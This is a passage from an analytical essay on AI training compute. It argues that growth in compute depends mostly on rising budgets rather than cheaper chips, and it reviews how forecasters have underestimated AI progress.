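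Factories have become far more expensive. A new one cost $2 billion in 2002, according to Tuomi, while in 2024 TSMC put the cost of its first three in Arizona at more than $65 billion. Moore expected expense to disrupt the trend before physics did, but the two are hard to separate because smaller features need more complex machines and more manufacturing steps. TSMC has had eager customers and plenty of money during its slowdown, so a loss of faith in Moore's Law is an unlikely cause, and the growing difficulty of the work is a much more likely one.

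## What the history implies for forecasts of AI computing power

The 2015 issue of the Computer History Museum's magazine that carried Brock's essay also carried a forecast about AI by Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who doubts that the economy has much influence on Moore's Law. He compared the human brain with a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. Google had trained this network in 2012 on 16,000 processor cores, and it had learned to pick out cats in unlabelled YouTube videos. It had a billion connections, whereas the brain has about 100 trillion. Jurvetson wrote that 17 doublings of Moore's Law would more than cover this 100,000-fold gap, which is correct because 17 doublings are a 131,072-fold increase.

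He did not say when, but his article gives two rates for price-performance. The amount of computation $1,000 buys had doubled every two years over 110 years, and every year over the last 30. The gap takes 17 doublings to close, which would take 17 years at the faster rate, until 2029, and 34 years at the slower one, until 2046. A larger network also needs more training. The number of calculations grows roughly with the number of connections multiplied by the number of examples, so if the examples also grew 100,000-fold, closing the gap would take 34 doublings and the dates would become 2046 and 2080.

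A bigger problem with the forecast is that it relies on better chips alone, as if a developer in 2029 would spend no more than Google spent in 2012. Developers soon began to spend far more, and Brock's history is useful because it is largely about who pays for a trend and why.

Brock does not appear to have published any forecast of AI computing power, so applying his history to the subject is an inference. His most relevant work is *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018), an essay on expert systems, which were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Brock finds precedents in the 1970s and 1980s for much of the current enthusiasm for machine learning and the commercial interest in it. The expert systems boom ended with companies and research funders withdrawing their money. That is a reason for forecasters to track investment in AI, but it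 does not give them a growth rate for computing power.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. It equals the money spent on those calculations multiplied by the number of calculations a dollar buys, so the yearly growth factors multiply too:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance.

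If compute grows fourfold in a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, for example, spending must grow about 2.9-fold.

According to *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives spending growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold that the institute reports for training costs. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for about three-quarters of the growth in compute and cheaper chips for one quarter. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for compute growth, fourfold to sixfold a year, would put the share due to budgets between 71 and 78 percent.

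The difference is easy to see in the time that Jurvetson's 17 doublings would take at each rate.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, Jurvetson's recent rate | 1 year | 17 years |
| Price-performance, his long-run rate | 2 years | 34 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.7 years | 29 years |
| Training compute since 2020 | 5.2 months | 7 years |

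According to a text reprinted by Human Progress, training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and has doubled roughly every six months since. The earlier rate is close to that of Moore's Law, which suggests that AI researchers' budgets grew little and that most of the increase came from better computers. Training compute grew 100-million-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023, whereas doubling every two years would have multiplied it by about 45.

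Koomey (2026) writes in *What's next for computing?* that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing", based on transistor counts for general-purpose processors up to 2025. AI chips have nevertheless doubled their performance per dollar every 1.7 years, partly because designers can find savings that transistor counts don't measure, such as circuits for less precise arithmetic. Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI found that price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Koomey thinks that large improvements are still possible, but that achieving them will require changes in organisation and business models as well as technology, a description Brock would probably recognise.

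For a forecaster, though, spending matters more than price-performance. If price-performance stopped improving, developers could keep compute on trend by raising spending fivefold a year instead of 3.4-fold. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow by only 49 percent a year.

### A scaling law has no dates

People who expect AI to keep improving often appeal to scaling laws, which are measured relations between the resources used to train a model and its performance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2025) that there was "no bend in the scaling laws". Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that progress will come at any particular speed.

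Suppose that a model's error rate falls by 11 percent whenever training compute grows tenfold (an invented figure). If compute grows fivefold a year, the next 11 percent reduction takes about 17 months. If budgets stay flat and price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, it takes almost six years. The scaling law is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how fast spending grows.

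Scaling laws are more like Moore's cost curves than his prediction of annual doubling. They give developers a reason to buy more computers, but when AI computing power reaches a given level depends on how many computers developers buy.

Brockman described OpenAI's "fundamental bet" as the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said the real question was whether one believes in continued progress. That belief can increase training compute, because people who hold it order more computers, but it cannot affect what the extra compute achieves. If performance stopped improving with scale, they would spend more money without getting better performance.

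### Building years ahead without a roadmap

AI developers, like the chipmakers of the 1990s, have to commit money long before they know whether the investment will pay off. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, with enough power for about a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest known data centre in November 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expected a "low double-digit" number in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

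These plans work only if many suppliers deliver together. At an event described in the Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush*, the chip engineer Bill Dally said that "the product is the whole system", which includes memory, networking, power delivery and cooling as well as processors. The audience overwhelmingly chose energy as the biggest bottleneck in future AI deployment, and the panellists largely agreed. A shortage of electricity can idle a finished data centre, much as a toolmaker's late delivery could idle a chip factory.

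Chipmakers dealt with this problem partly through a public, industry-wide roadmap. AI has no equivalent. Nvidia announces its chips in advance, which helps its customers plan, but that is one supplier's schedule. It includes no agreed target for how much computing power AI developers will buy, and they have made quite different bets.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complained in December 2025 that some companies were taking too much risk with their spending. OpenAI later told investors that it had a large advantage in compute. Tae Kim sided with OpenAI in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, arguing that Anthropic had underestimated demand. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

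The deal shows how AI developers can manage without a roadmap, up to a point. A data centre can train almost anybody's models, so a company that has built too much can rent it to one that has built too little. A chipmaker whose factory wasn't ready for the next generation of chips couldn't use a machine designed to print them. But renting only moves existing computing power between companies. When everybody underestimates demand, prices rise. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

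The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, much faster than chipmakers' costs grew. The price of an advanced chip factory rose by roughly 11 percent a year between 2002 and 2024.

### How long budgets can keep growing

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the AI capital spending of these cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of world output. Some of the money goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, so not all of it buys new computing power.

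Multiplying growth in spending by growth in price-performance also works for the whole industry. If spending on chips grows 1.7-fold a year and their price-performance grows 1.49-fold, the industry should buy 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing at that rate.

OpenAI's compute has grown faster than this, about fourfold a year, which is possible only while a developer's share of the total is rising. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than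 the total supply.

To keep compute growing fourfold a year from then on, the whole industry would have to raise its spending about 2.7-fold a year. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would need $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029, $19 trillion in 2030 and $52 trillion in 2031, which is about half of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It does not expect compute growth to stop suddenly, because even flat spending would add new and better chips every year.

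Growth in training compute depends mainly on larger budgets, which is a stronger reason to expect an eventual slowdown than any that applied to Moore's Law in its first decades. Smaller components made each chip more useful for about the same price, so the industry could double the complexity of its chips without doubling its budget. In Brock's terms, the growth in training compute is even more of a human achievement than Moore's Law was, and for the same reason it is easier to interrupt.

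Growth in AI computing power depends on money from lenders, investors and customers, any of whom could interrupt it. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, in a summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. The company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. So far customers have supplied a good deal of the money. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

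Governments can change the pace too. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits what Chinese developers can buy at any price. A forecast for Chinese developers has to include this effect, though a worldwide forecast can miss it because companies elsewhere may buy the chips instead.

### Forecasters who expected too little

A trend that depends on people need not slow down, however, since people can also decide to pay more. In 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that growth in AI's use of computing power could not continue for long and might already have begun to slow. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model of 2012, or about 5.3-fold growth a year. CSET cited the expense of training and the limited supply of chips. Both were real constraints, yet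 growth since 2020 has averaged fivefold a year. Companies were willing to pay far more than had seemed likely, so CSET made much the same mistake as Patrick Haggerty made about chips in 1964.

Forecasts of what AI can do have often been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with the results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end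 of the year, and the two companies passed that in July.

The revenue figure matters most here, because revenue pays for computers. The mathematics scores are weaker evidence about compute, since better training methods can raise them without more compute. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd therefore often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and these forecasts were wrong because the new trend continued.

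"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median was close on most tests. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent, but the median was 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable targets had run at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027, their scenario of very rapid development. In July they raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

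The nearest thing in AI to Moore's graph is probably the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes about half the time. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes extending this trend in January 2026, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, which Cotra raised to 24 in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, a new model scored about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

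AI may now be helping to speed up its own development. Computers similarly helped chipmakers design better chips, though the effect was milder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They now expect AI systems that outperform the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

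That forecast is about capabilities, and computing power could take a different course. An AI that does research can get more from each chip by finding a better training method, but somebody still has to build the power stations and chip factories. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute to grow more slowly, which would hold back progress unless automated research made up for it. The November forecast also assumes that people do not deliberately slow the work down, a condition that Brock's readers would find familiar.
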